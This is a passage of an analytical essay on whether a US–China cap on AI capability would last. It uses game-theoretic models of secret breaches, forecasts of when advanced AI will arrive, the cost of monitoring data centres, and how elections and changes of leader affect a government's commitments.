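The effect disappears if both parties would spend the money the same way. An uncertain election might not discourage an American government from starting a secret AI programme if the government expected the opposition to use the resulting lead much as it would. Garfinkel also assumes that strong checks and balances help a democracy turn taxes into public spending more efficiently, which makes arms cheaper. A democracy could therefore spend more on arms than an autocracy despite its elections.

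### How soon would a breach pay?

The standard condition for a quick breach still holds, and under it more patience always makes the cap easier to keep. Fearon's argument is about the negotiations before a cap exists, and he agrees that patience helps once one is in place. The secret programme example depends on a delay between paying for a breach and benefiting from it.

That delay is probably short for companies at the frontier. They already own the data centres and employ the researchers, so breaching a cap could just mean going ahead with a training run they had agreed not to start. They could use the new model internally as soon as it was ready. Google's run of releases in October and November suggests that the leading companies usually have something close to completion, although release dates do not show how long each model took to develop. Where the leader is less than a year ahead,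 a few months of extra progress could change who is in front.

If the cap came with monitoring of known data centres, a government that wanted to breach it secretly would need a new site, and would pay for it long before it gained anything. A country that started well behind would also have to wait, because its first year or two of secret work would only bring it level. By delaying the gains from a breach, better monitoring could make impatient governments less likely to attempt one. Inspectors would then need to worry more about governments that plan far ahead.

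The evidence for this division is indirect because it comes from companies competing openly, not from anyone breaking a cap. It suggests that the standard condition is the better guide to whether today's leading developers would keep a cap. The two governments have yet to agree on any limit, so they face Fearon's bargaining problem first.

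## What do beliefs that advanced AI is near do to a cap?

A belief that very advanced AI is near shortens the expected life of a capability cap only if that AI would arrive soon even with the cap in place. Most published forecasts are for a world without a cap, and a cap that worked would delay the dates they give. A party that thinks such AI is near is still tempted to breach the cap, because it might build the AI before the others respond. But a government that also thinks the AI would be dangerous has more reason to want a cap.

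### From a median date to a yearly risk

In the running example, the leader gave the cap an 80 percent chance of still being useful after a year. A number like this can come from a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. A forecaster's median is the date by which arrival is as likely as not. If the median is T years away and the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through any one year without arrival is 0.5^(1/T). For a three-year median, that chance is about 79 percent, so the yearly risk is about 21 percent.

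If the arrival of advanced AI makes the cap pointless no matter who builds it, the leader's effective discount factor is the chance that it doesn't arrive that year, multiplied by the leader's patience (0.95) and chance of staying in office (0.71).

| Median arrival | Risk of arrival per year | Leader's effective discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year away | 50% | 0.34 |
| 2 years away | 29% | 0.48 |
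| 3 years away | 21% | 0.53 |
| 24 years away | 3% | 0.65 |

A leader needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep the cap, so the cap fails once the leader's median forecast for advanced AI is less than about two years and four months away. A leader who gave full weight to the years after leaving office would keep the cap until the median was 13 months away. A leader who thought the other side was equally likely to race or keep the cap would need a discount factor of 0.6, which requires a median at least six years away.

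### What the forecasters expect

Current forecasts fall on both sides of these lines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all wrote on November 10 that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI alone over the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, which is a risk of about 31 to 60 percent a year.

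Lifland and his co-authors drew their main new evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Lifland's team calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. The chance of that was below 4 percent in even the most aggressive of their forecasts three months earlier. Outsiders can't fully check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

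Other readers of the same evidence are less certain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of the research tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than these forecasts imply. But Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, so his evidence doesn't contradict METR's findings about Anthropic.

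The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date. In April and May the institute asked AI experts when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century, the chance of AGI arriving is about 2 percent a year until 2039 and a little under 3 percent a year after that.

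These experts may underestimate how fast AI is progressing. They predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks about 3.4 hours long with 80 percent reliability, and one model had already reached 3.1 hours in May. They also answered before METR's report appeared.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Assumed pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
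| Sentinel, a forecasting team | AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task | Median 2039 | No slowdown by governments or companies, and no catastrophe |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 | None stated |

Part of the disagreement is about which event to forecast. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that a well-known AGI question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, defines AGI in a way that requires robotics but not the ability to work on long projects or produce new scientific insights. A system could meet that definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Such a system would not necessarily make a cap on frontier research pointless.

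Technical assumptions can matter just as much. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the model that Lifland and his colleagues then used, because changing one parameter could move its forecast for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. A change that large would determine whether the leader in the running example breaches the cap or keeps it.

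### Progress that a cap would stop

A two-year forecast that assumes no slowdown can't be used in the effective discount factor without adjustment. In August the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, clarified that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Some of its forecasters had already been assuming this, although the project's documentation implied otherwise. The forecasts therefore estimate how soon advanced AI would arrive if everybody raced, but a party deciding whether to keep a cap needs to know how soon it would arrive if the parties held back.

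Under a cap, the remaining risk comes from developers outside the agreement and from secret work inside it. Suppose the median time to advanced AI without a cap is two years, and the cap removes some share of the hazard rate.

| Share of the hazard that the cap removes | Median arrival under the cap | Leader's effective discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 0.48 |
| A quarter | 2.7 years | 0.52 |
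| Half | 4 years | 0.56 |
| Four fifths | 10 years | 0.63 |

If the median time to advanced AI without a cap is two years, the cap has to reduce the hazard of its arrival by only about 15 percent for the leader to comply. If the median is one year, the cap has to reduce it by 57 percent. Belief that advanced AI is near is also partly self-fulfilling. A government that expects the cap to fail plans around the two-year median and breaches, while one that expects it to work has a longer future to protect and so more reason to comply.

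How much of the hazard a real cap would remove depends mostly on who joins, but also on when it is agreed. The AI Futures Project estimates that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones. An American cap without China would leave most of the hazard in place, while a cap that both countries kept would leave only the hazard from developers who are further behind. Lifland and his co-authors think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. If a cap were agreed after such a theft, much more capability would already be available for secret use.

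### Why the racing forecast still matters

A party that breaches the cap is racing again, so forecasts that assume a race show how soon it might reach the prize. If it could advance as fast as the whole field would without a cap, and the others took a year to respond, its chance of reaching the prize first, q, would equal the yearly risk in the opening table.

The earlier lottery can be used to measure how strong this temptation is. Suppose arrival means lasting dominance worth 6 a round, and failure means an ordinary race worth 1. If the chance of arrival is q, the breacher expects 1 + 5q in each later round, and the critical discount factor becomes 2/(4 − 5q). That is 0.52 if the median arrival date is 24 years away, 0.67 if it is three years away and 0.79 if it is two. If the median is less than about 16 months away, no amount of patience would be enough to sustain the cap.

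A cap can therefore remove most of the hazard and still fail. If the leader expects racing to bring advanced AI in two years, a cap that removes four fifths of the hazard of arrival gives the leader a discount factor of 0.63, but resisting the prize takes 0.79. This calculation is harsh on the cap, because it assumes a secret programme moves as fast as an open race and ignores the danger of losing control. If the secret programme caused arrival at only a tenth of the racing hazard rate, its chance of winning within the year would fall to about 3 percent, and a discount factor of 0.52 would be enough. Denying computing power to a party that breaks the cap matters more as the prize gets closer.

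### When near AI is also dangerous

People who expect advanced AI soonest are often the most eager to slow it down. Lifland and his co-authors want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, has also called for a pause, according to Mowshowitz. They fear that companies will not learn to control such systems in time.

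This fear can offset a shorter horizon. With a two-year median, the leader in the running example would keep the cap if the payoff from a race were about 0.8 instead of 1, or if a lone breach were worth 4.8 instead of 5. With a one-year median, the leader would breach the cap even if a race were worth nothing, unless the danger also reduced the value of a lone breach to about 4.

Fear of advanced AI helps keep a cap in place only if the leaders who decide share it. The Indian Express reported that President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. A leader who expects advanced AI soon and isn't worried by it has a shorter horizon and a stronger temptation to break the cap, with no fear to offset them.

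### What a rival's haste reveals

The two governments could also expect advanced AI at different dates. If no cap could change those dates, an American president who expected it in two years would have an effective discount factor of 0.48, and a Chinese leader in the same position who expected it in 24 years would have one of 0.65. The cap would fail even though the Chinese leader wanted to keep it, because the less patient party decides whether it lasts.

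Neither side would know the other's forecast, but each would see how fast the other was moving. Suppose China thinks there is a 30 percent chance that advanced AI is near. It also thinks there is an 80 percent chance that American companies would hurry if they believed this, and a 40 percent chance that they would hurry for ordinary commercial reasons if they didn't. If the companies hurry, China should raise its estimate from 30 to 46 percent. If they would hurry whatever they believed, China should leave its estimate at 30 percent.

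Anthropic's case shows how hard it is for rivals to interpret a developer's haste. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Amodei published his September essay during METR's assessment, which found the company moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. A rival could conclude that the call for restraint was insincere, that Anthropic feared what it was seeing in its own laboratory, or that it would lose too much by slowing down alone. Much of the evidence that would help a rival decide is private. Three of the models behind the speed-up finished training between July and October, and Anthropic hadn't released any of them.

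Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. So rivals learn that Anthropic is accelerating but not exactly why. If they speed up in response, Anthropic may mistake their reaction for independent evidence that advanced AI is near.

### A cap with a visible clock

Forecasts make the end of a cap uncertain. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a cap whose end both sides could foresee. In its example, one country is six months behind the other and gets about 81 percent of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's methods. When both pause, the leader stops producing new methods to absorb, so a follower that cheated would have to rely increasingly on its own research and would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused.

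But both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme can move faster the later it starts. The follower's catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of the pause and 5.7 months after two, although the visible gap between the countries stays the same. The response window is this catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart. The leader must discover the breach within that window for its response to be effective.

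To deter a breach, inspectors need at least a 32 percent chance, the figure given earlier, of discovering it within that window. If they discover secret programmes at an average rate of m per month, the chance of discovery within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so mw must be at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times m. Neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the difference between its payoff from mutual restraint (2.5) and from a race (1.0). The highest m they will accept is therefore 1.5/27, or about one discovery every 18 months. Dividing 0.383 by that rate gives a critical response window of 6.89 months.

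The follower's catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter a breach, but only on terms that neither country would accept.

| Cost of monitoring | Leader restarts at once | Restart takes 1 month | Restart takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| Baseline | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
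| Twice the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

*The last review date at which the two countries could support a planned 36-month pause.*

Beliefs about how suddenly AI will take off hardly affect these dates. In Gan's baseline, 18 months pass between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses scientists in every field. Doubling that to 36 months moves the last date only from month 18.9 to 19.1. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the last date falls to month 10.9. Two governments could therefore disagree about AI timelines and still agree on when their cap would become too expensive to monitor, provided they agreed on how fast computing power will grow.

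The leader and the follower would also have to agree on how close they were. A follower that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and the two could not sustain any pause at the baseline monitoring cost.

In Gan's model, a pause can fail because a race is too dangerous or because it is not dangerous enough. In his high-risk scenario, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather stay paused than answer a breach by racing, so its threat to race is empty and no monitoring can deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat credible, and the countries can sustain the pause from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where that risk is 28 percent, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little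 that the countries can sustain the pause only for the first few days.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so his dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in his simulation a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced level first. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

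### Would a foreseen end bring the collapse forward?

Gan solves the game for one review date at a time and doesn't work out what happens when governments look ahead to later ones. Extending his argument, we can ask whether governments that look ahead would wait until month 18.9.

At the last review where the cap is supportable in Gan's analysis, monitoring and the threat of a restart deter a breach without any promise of later cooperation. Two governments that knew the cap would soon lapse could therefore still keep it at month 18, and cooperation wouldn't unravel backward from that review as it ordinarily would.

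However, the payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint assumes that the countries complete the pause. If they expect it to collapse into a race, restraint is worth less to them, so they will pay less for monitoring and have more to gain from a breach. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 2.3 percent after a 36-month pause, 6.7 percent after 24 months and 27 percent after 12. If ending at month 24 instead of month 36 also added 4.4 percentage points to the risk in his game, restraint would be worth about 2.37, and the last supportable date would move from month 18.9 to about month 9. Ending the pause around month 9 would add far more than 4.4 points, and once restraint is worth less than about 2.26, the countries can't support the pause even at the start.

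On this rough calculation, the agreement could fail to begin if countries foresee its end. The problem disappears if monitoring costs half as much and the leader can restart at once. The countries can then support the pause through month 31.8, after which a country that broke the agreement would start too late to catch up. Gan suggests that repeated renewal could make agreement easier, but that would help only if governments expected monitoring to keep pace with growing computing power.

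### What interest rates could reveal

Governments and companies may not reveal their timelines, but investors' expectations should affect real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have argued that expecting transformative AI should raise these rates, whether people think it will go well or badly. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings. In a textbook model, expecting consumption to grow by 10 percent a year instead of 2 adds about 8 percentage points to the real rate, and a 3 percent yearly risk of extinction adds about 3.

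Market data from 2023 suggest that investors weren't expecting AGI soon. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reported real interest rates of 1.2 percent over one year and 1.6 percent over 30 years on May 10, 2023, and found that asset prices looked normal too. It took the one-year rate as strong evidence against AGI within 20 years. But investors could have been wrong, and the figures are more than three years older than METR's report. Interest rates are also a poor measure of fear about AI, since a trader who bets on a catastrophe can't collect if everyone dies.

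Higher real rates would weaken a cap slightly. If the leader discounted at a real rate of 10 percent, the effective discount factor in the running example would fall from 0.54 to about 0.51, and the cap would still hold. Shortening the leader's median forecast for advanced AI from three years to two would weaken the cap more, unless the cap itself could delay AI's arrival.

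## How do elections and changes of leader affect a government's word?

A leader is most tempted to break a capability cap shortly before an election or the end of a final term, because someone else may have to deal with the race that follows. The hope of re-election can give a leader a reason to keep the cap, but only if voters would notice a breach and punish the leader for it. A leader who keeps the cap can't guarantee that the next leader will. Institutions that outlast their leaders reduce this risk, but the United States has abandoned both a nuclear agreement and its own AI rules after changes of president. A new president could equally agree to a cap.

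### When the risk falls in election years

The leader in the running example has a 50 percent chance of still being in office in two years. If the risk of losing office is the same every year, the effective discount factor is 0.54 and the cap holds. But elected leaders mostly lose office at elections. Suppose the leader faces an election every second year, has a 50 percent chance of winning it, and can't be removed any other way.

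In a year without an election, the leader values next year's payoff at 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76, of this year's. In an election year the figure is half that, 0.38. The leader is no less patient than before and exactly as likely to be in office in two years.

To check, we can compare what a breach gains now with what it costs later. Breaching pays 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. Afterwards both sides race and the leader gets 1 a year instead of 3, a loss of 2 in every later year. If F is the present value of those losses in an election year and G is their value in a year without an election, then

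F = 0.38 × (2 + G),

G = 0.76 × (2 + F).

Solving the two equations gives F = 1.88 and G = 2.95. In an election year, the future losses of 1.88 are smaller than the immediate gain of 2, so the leader breaches. When the same risk was spread evenly, the losses were worth 2.32 every year.

In years without an election, losses of 2.95 would deter a breach if the cap could survive the next election year. But the other side foresees that it won't, and races in the election year to avoid getting 0. The leader then has no future restraint to lose, so breaches a year earlier. The cap therefore fails every year, although the temptation is too strong only in election years, which come every second year.

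| When the leader can lose office | Chance of staying | Future losses from a breach in an election year | Does the cap hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same rate every year | 50% over two years | 2.32 | Yes |
| At an election every two years | 50% | 1.88 | No |
| At an election every two years | 55% | 2.16 | Yes |
| At an election every four years | 40% | 1.95 | No |
| At an election every four years | 50% | 2.53 | Yes |

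*In the first row, the losses are the same in every year. The immediate gain from a breach is 2 throughout.*

The result depends on how likely the leader is to win re-election. With elections every two years, a leader would keep the cap if the chance of winning were just above 52 percent. With elections every four years, 41 percent would be enough, because a victory would give the leader three secure years.

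### Voters who punish a breach

So far, the leader's chance of winning has not depended on keeping the cap. Conconi and Sahuguet (2009), in *Policymakers' horizon and the sustainability of international cooperation*, drop that assumption. In their model, two countries that last for ever play a prisoner's dilemma, but their policymakers serve limited terms that voters can renew. Conconi and Sahuguet show that such policymakers can find it easier to cooperate than ones who stay in power for ever. A policymaker who wants another term could lose it, as well as the other country's cooperation, by breaking the agreement.

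A later model of war and peace makes it possible to calculate the effect. In Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi's *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace* (2017), leaders care about their country's payoffs even when they are out of power, and they also enjoy holding office. An autocrat keeps the job whatever happens, so the critical discount factor is the usual (B − C)/(B − N), or 0.5 with the numbers in the payoff table. If voters always re-elect a leader who cooperates and always dismiss one who doesn't, the critical discount factor falls to

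(B − C)/(B − N + Z),

where Z is the value of one more round in office. It is 0.4 if Z is 1, and 0.25 if Z is 4.

Real voters are less consistent. If a breach only lowered the leader's chance of winning each later election from 60 to 40 percent, the critical discount factor with Z at 1 would be about 0.48. Voters would then make little difference unless the leader valued office much more.

The model also explains why term limits matter. A president in a final term cannot be re-elected and so needs the same discount factor as an autocrat. A president in the first of two terms needs one between those of an autocrat and a leader without term limits. This matches the pattern in earlier data that Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi used, which cover military conflict in 177 countries since 1816. Pairs of democracies whose leaders could run again fought each other less than other pairs did. The difference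 disappeared when at least one leader faced a binding term limit. Under two-term limits, conflict was more likely in the second term.

Voters are probably a weaker check on breaches of an AI cap than on war. They see a war and bear its costs almost immediately, but they might not learn of a secret training programme for years, and its first visible effect could be faster economic growth. Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi found that voters who judge leaders by results make a breach more tempting, because its early gains bring extra votes. The later political cost of a conflict can still outweigh those gains.

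Another result is that a democracy and an autocracy, such as the United States and China, need the same discount factor as two autocracies, because both leaders have to want the agreement to last. American voters could make their own government more reliable, but they couldn't do the same for China's.

Elections can even encourage the wrong kind of cooperation. Conconi and Sahuguet find that if voters mostly remember recent events, leaders may "collude" to win re-election. An earlier version of the paper, Sahuguet and Conconi's *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, staggers the two countries' terms of office. With the payoffs in the table, each leader could let the other exceed the cap in the other's election year. Each would average 2.5 instead of 3, but would get the 5 just before the vote. Term limits can help here, since a leader who can't run again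 has no use for the favour. A Chinese leader also has no comparable election to win, so an American president would have to offer something else in return.

### Accusations before an election

Trade policy provides more direct evidence that the electoral calendar changes how presidents treat international agreements. Conconi, DeRemer and colleagues studied the 107 complaints that the United States filed at the World Trade Organization (WTO) from 1995 to 2014 in *Suspiciously Timed Trade Disputes* (2016). In the last year of a president's first term, the United States was 13.5 to 21.7 percentage points more likely to file at least one complaint on behalf of a given industry. In one of their models, the chance of a complaint rises from about 10 percent in other years to about 23 percent. The last year of a second term had no such effect.

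The complaints also tended to favour industries that employ many people in swing states, where neither party has a secure majority. On September 17, 2012, the Obama administration accused China of subsidising car parts while the president was campaigning in Ohio, which has many parts suppliers. Conconi, DeRemer and their co-authors attribute the pattern to voters' wish to return favours. A voter who slightly prefers the challenger may still vote for a president who has just defended a local industry.

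The result holds after adjusting for unemployment, exchange rates and differences between industries, but the data contain only three re-election years. A complaint asks the WTO to settle an accusation that another government broke the rules, so the study measures readiness to accuse rather than breaches. That readiness could help or harm an AI cap. A president looking for votes might investigate suspicious Chinese data centres more thoroughly, or might accuse China of cheating on weak evidence. The WTO has procedures for judging complaints. If an AI cap had none, China might treat a false accusation as the first step back to a race.

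Elections also affect how members of Congress vote. In Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi's *Policymakers' Horizon and Trade Reforms*, which covers major trade bills since the early 1970s, senators, who serve six years, were more likely to support freer trade than House members, who serve two. The difference disappeared for senators who faced election at the same time as the House. A formal treaty on AI would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and about a third of senators are always within two years of the end of their terms. An approaching election made senators less likely to support freer trade, which could lose them votes, but it could make them more likely to support an AI cap that voters wanted.

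### A president who can't run again

The US Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, so a second-term president knows in advance when they will leave office. A president who cared about nothing after that date would lose nothing later by breaching a cap in the final year. The other side would expect this breach, so neither side could secure future cooperation by complying the year before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the cap would fail from the first year of the term.

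Taken literally, this would mean that no second-term president could keep a self-enforcing agreement. Presidents have kept such agreements, so most must care about what happens after they leave, though they don't have to care very much. Suppose a departing president has the patience and the risk of outside progress from the running example, and expects every successor to keep the cap. If the president gave later years full weight, the losses from a breach would be 6.33. The cap holds if later years get at least 32 percent of the weight of years in office, because 32 percent of 6.33 is about 2, the gain from a breach.

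What the president expects of successors matters just as much. If the president gives later years full weight but sees less than a 32 percent chance that the next president will keep the cap, breaching first is again the better choice. If the president gives later years half weight, that threshold rises to 63 percent. A president who expects the other party to win and abandon the cap may see little reason to protect it.

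A long delay in detecting breaches makes this worse. The other side might not discover a breach from a president's last year until after the inauguration, and the successor would have to face the response.

### Institutions that outlast their leaders

In *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986), the economist Jacques Crémer explained how an organisation can maintain cooperation even though every member will eventually leave. In his model, people at different stages of their careers work together. The oldest have no future in the organisation, so nothing deters them from slacking. Younger members keep working because if they slacked, their colleagues would stop working too, and they would lose the benefit of other people's effort in their own final years. New members keep arriving, so there is always someone with a reason to continue.

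A president in the final year of office resembles the oldest member of such an organisation. The vice-president, ambitious members of the president's party and senior officials expect to still be there when the consequences of a breach arrive, and they can object, resign or tell Congress. An institution that was certain to survive and made the decision itself would have an effective discount factor of 0.76, the same as a leader who gives full weight to the years after leaving office. It would lose more than three times as much from a breach as it gained.

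This protection is weaker if one person can decide alone. In Sahuguet and Conconi's model, where one policymaker at a time acts for each country, the best cooperative outcome is possible only when policymakers can win another term. The American president has wide freedom over foreign policy and could order a secret programme without asking Congress as a whole. The companies would still have to build it, and many of their employees have signed public calls for restraint, so the programme might not stay secret for long.

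### Punishing the leader instead of the country

Other countries can also punish a leader for breaking an agreement without committing both sides to a permanent race. In *Trust and Cooperation through Agent-Specific Punishments* (2000), Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith proposed a strategy in which a country refuses to cooperate with a foreign leader who has cheated but resumes cooperation once someone else takes over. Citizens then have a reason to remove the cheat, because replacing the leader restores the benefits of cooperation. Where they can remove a leader easily, as in most democracies, leaders have more to fear from breaking their word.

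This punishment is as severe as grim trigger for the leader in the running example, who ignores everything after leaving office. Under both, the leader faces a race for the rest of his or her time in power, which is a loss of 2.32 if the risk of losing office is the same every year. For an otherwise identical leader who counts later years in full, the loss falls from 6.33 under grim trigger to 2.32 under this punishment, because the successor gets the cap back. That is still just above the gain of 2, and this punishment is much more likely to end the race.

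The strategy works badly at the end of a term, because a president who breached the cap a few months before leaving would expect the punishment to end at the inauguration. A previous leader's AI breach would also be harder to forgive than a broken trade deal. A new president can lift a tariff, but would inherit any model that the previous one had built in secret. Unless the new government gave up that advantage, China would have to accept being behind in order to resume cooperation.

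The strategy also puts little extra pressure on a government that its citizens can't easily replace. The United States could refuse to deal with a Chinese leader who had cheated, but ordinary Chinese citizens couldn't easily end the dispute by choosing a new one.

### How often do new leaders break old promises?

In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel tested how leadership changes affect military alliances. When a new leader relied on different groups in society from their predecessor, non-democratic states became more likely to violate their alliances, but the change made little difference in democracies. Democratic leaders change more often, but each change usually seems to disturb foreign commitments less.

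This should make the United States somewhat more trustworthy than one would expect from its frequent elections, and a future succession in China somewhat more worrying. But a new leader may find a cap easier to abandon than an alliance, because a cap gives up an advantage over a rival instead of supporting a friend.

The nuclear agreement with Iran shows how quickly that can happen. In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty. Trump, who had campaigned against it, withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year and then began to exceed them.

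The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal because its new president valued the agreement less than his predecessor had. Iran had not cheated, so the withdrawal was not a punishment, and the United States did not need to hide what it was doing. Inspections can't prevent a failure of this kind. China was a party to the deal, so its leaders have good reason to ask whether an American promise on AI would survive the next election.

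The United States has changed its domestic AI rules even faster. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and share safety test results. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The order set no caps and made no promises to other countries, but its revocation shows how easily a president can cancel an executive order, whereas repealing a law takes an act of Congress.

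The same president made both reversals, each time undoing a Democratic predecessor's work, so they are poor evidence of how American presidents generally behave. The 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences survived five changes of president before George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002. Its history suggests that a cap agreed between rivals could last through many elections, but that Senate approval would not prevent a later president from leaving it.

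An open withdrawal would give the other side time to respond. Suppose that a Chinese leader is certain to stay in office, with the same patience and risk of outside progress as in the running example, and that the only danger from Washington is that whoever wins the presidency every four years might openly leave the cap. Both sides would then race. By the same calculation as for four-year elections, the Chinese leader keeps the cap if there is at least a 41 percent chance that the United States will stay in. If the new president breached the cap secretly instead, China would get 0 until it found out, so it would need more confidence that the United States would comply.

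### Xi's long tenure

Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, and in 2018 the country removed the two-term limit on its presidency. With the running example's numbers, a leader certain to stay in office would comfortably keep the cap. Xi, who was born in 1953, can't be certain of staying indefinitely, but he has no fixed last day in office from which American negotiators could reason backwards, as Chinese negotiators can with a second-term American president.

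A long tenure makes China's position more predictable while the same leader is in charge. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel's findings suggest that the risk of a change comes later, when someone with different supporters takes over. But a long tenure doesn't guarantee that a leader wants a cap, and the calculations about secret programmes showed that some patient leaders would invest in a breach.

### Trump and the 2026 midterms

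Trump can't run again after his second term ends in January 2029, but his short horizon is probably not the main obstacle to a cap. His administration has argued that AI companies should regulate themselves and race ahead so that China doesn't win, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. A leader who values winning that highly would reject a cap even with decades left in office.

Voters can't remove Trump at another election, but they can punish his party. The Democrats won a sweeping victory in the midterm elections of November 2026, and AI had become a campaign issue. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, David Krueger (2026), an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues that voters want a pause on AI development itself. He notes that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had focused her campaign on an immediate moratorium on building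 data centres. Governor Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire adopted the call for a moratorium and won re-election in a difficult race. Of 41 ballot measures related to data centres, 40 went against the industry.

These results are weak evidence that voters would enforce an AI cap, though they resemble the models in which voters reward restraint and dismiss leaders who refuse it. People also oppose data centres because of power bills and local disruption, and Krueger, who founded a nonprofit that warns about AI risks, is campaigning for an international moratorium. Polls that ask about AI directly are better evidence. Krueger cites one in which 70 percent of Democrats wanted American companies to pause on their own until Congress acts, despite Chinese competition. That poll shows support for starting a pause, but not that voters would still defend one several years later if China seemed to be catching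 up.

In October, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that AI industry leaders were bracing for Democratic control of Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. Shares in AI companies fell sharply after the vote. Within days, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should top the Democratic agenda "on day one". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence.

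But the new Congress can't agree on a cap with China by itself, because only the president can conclude an international agreement. Trump can also veto a domestic limit, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. The investor Ritesh Malik told NDTV that he considers sweeping new laws unlikely before 2029. He expects hearings with the heads of AI companies, closer scrutiny of data centres and a fight over whether the federal government can override state AI laws. Praveen Agrawal, an executive also quoted there, thinks capacity already under construction will keep model upgrades on track through 2028.

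The midterms have therefore changed expectations more than policy. Companies and foreign governments that had assumed the United States would never accept a cap now have to consider that it might accept one in a little over two years.

### Negotiating before the next election

China could respond to that possibility by waiting or hurrying. *Re-election and Renegotiation* models talks with a government that voters may replace, and gives the Iran deal and the Paris climate agreement as recent examples. Any agreement reached before the election becomes the starting point for renegotiation afterwards. The threat of a new government can make agreement more likely or cause the talks to fail, and it changes how the countries divide the gains. Smith (2022), in *In the Shadow of Elections*, similarly examines how the best proposals differ before and after a vote.

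If Chinese leaders expected the next president to want a cap more than Trump does, they could wait for better terms in 2029. If they expected the next president to insist on more intrusive inspections, they would have reason to settle earlier and use that agreement as the baseline. Trump could also use the prospect of a tougher successor to demand concessions now. Both sides would reassess their positions as the polls changed, which may make a stable offer hard to find close to the 2028 election.

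Fear of a successor can make a government more willing to sign a treaty. In *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, Harstad and Kessler model environmental policy under politicians who want future governments to act sustainably but prefer to spend freely while in office. A treaty lets these politicians commit later governments. In the model, more countries join than would if politicians' preferences stayed the same over time, especially when politics is unstable and polarised.

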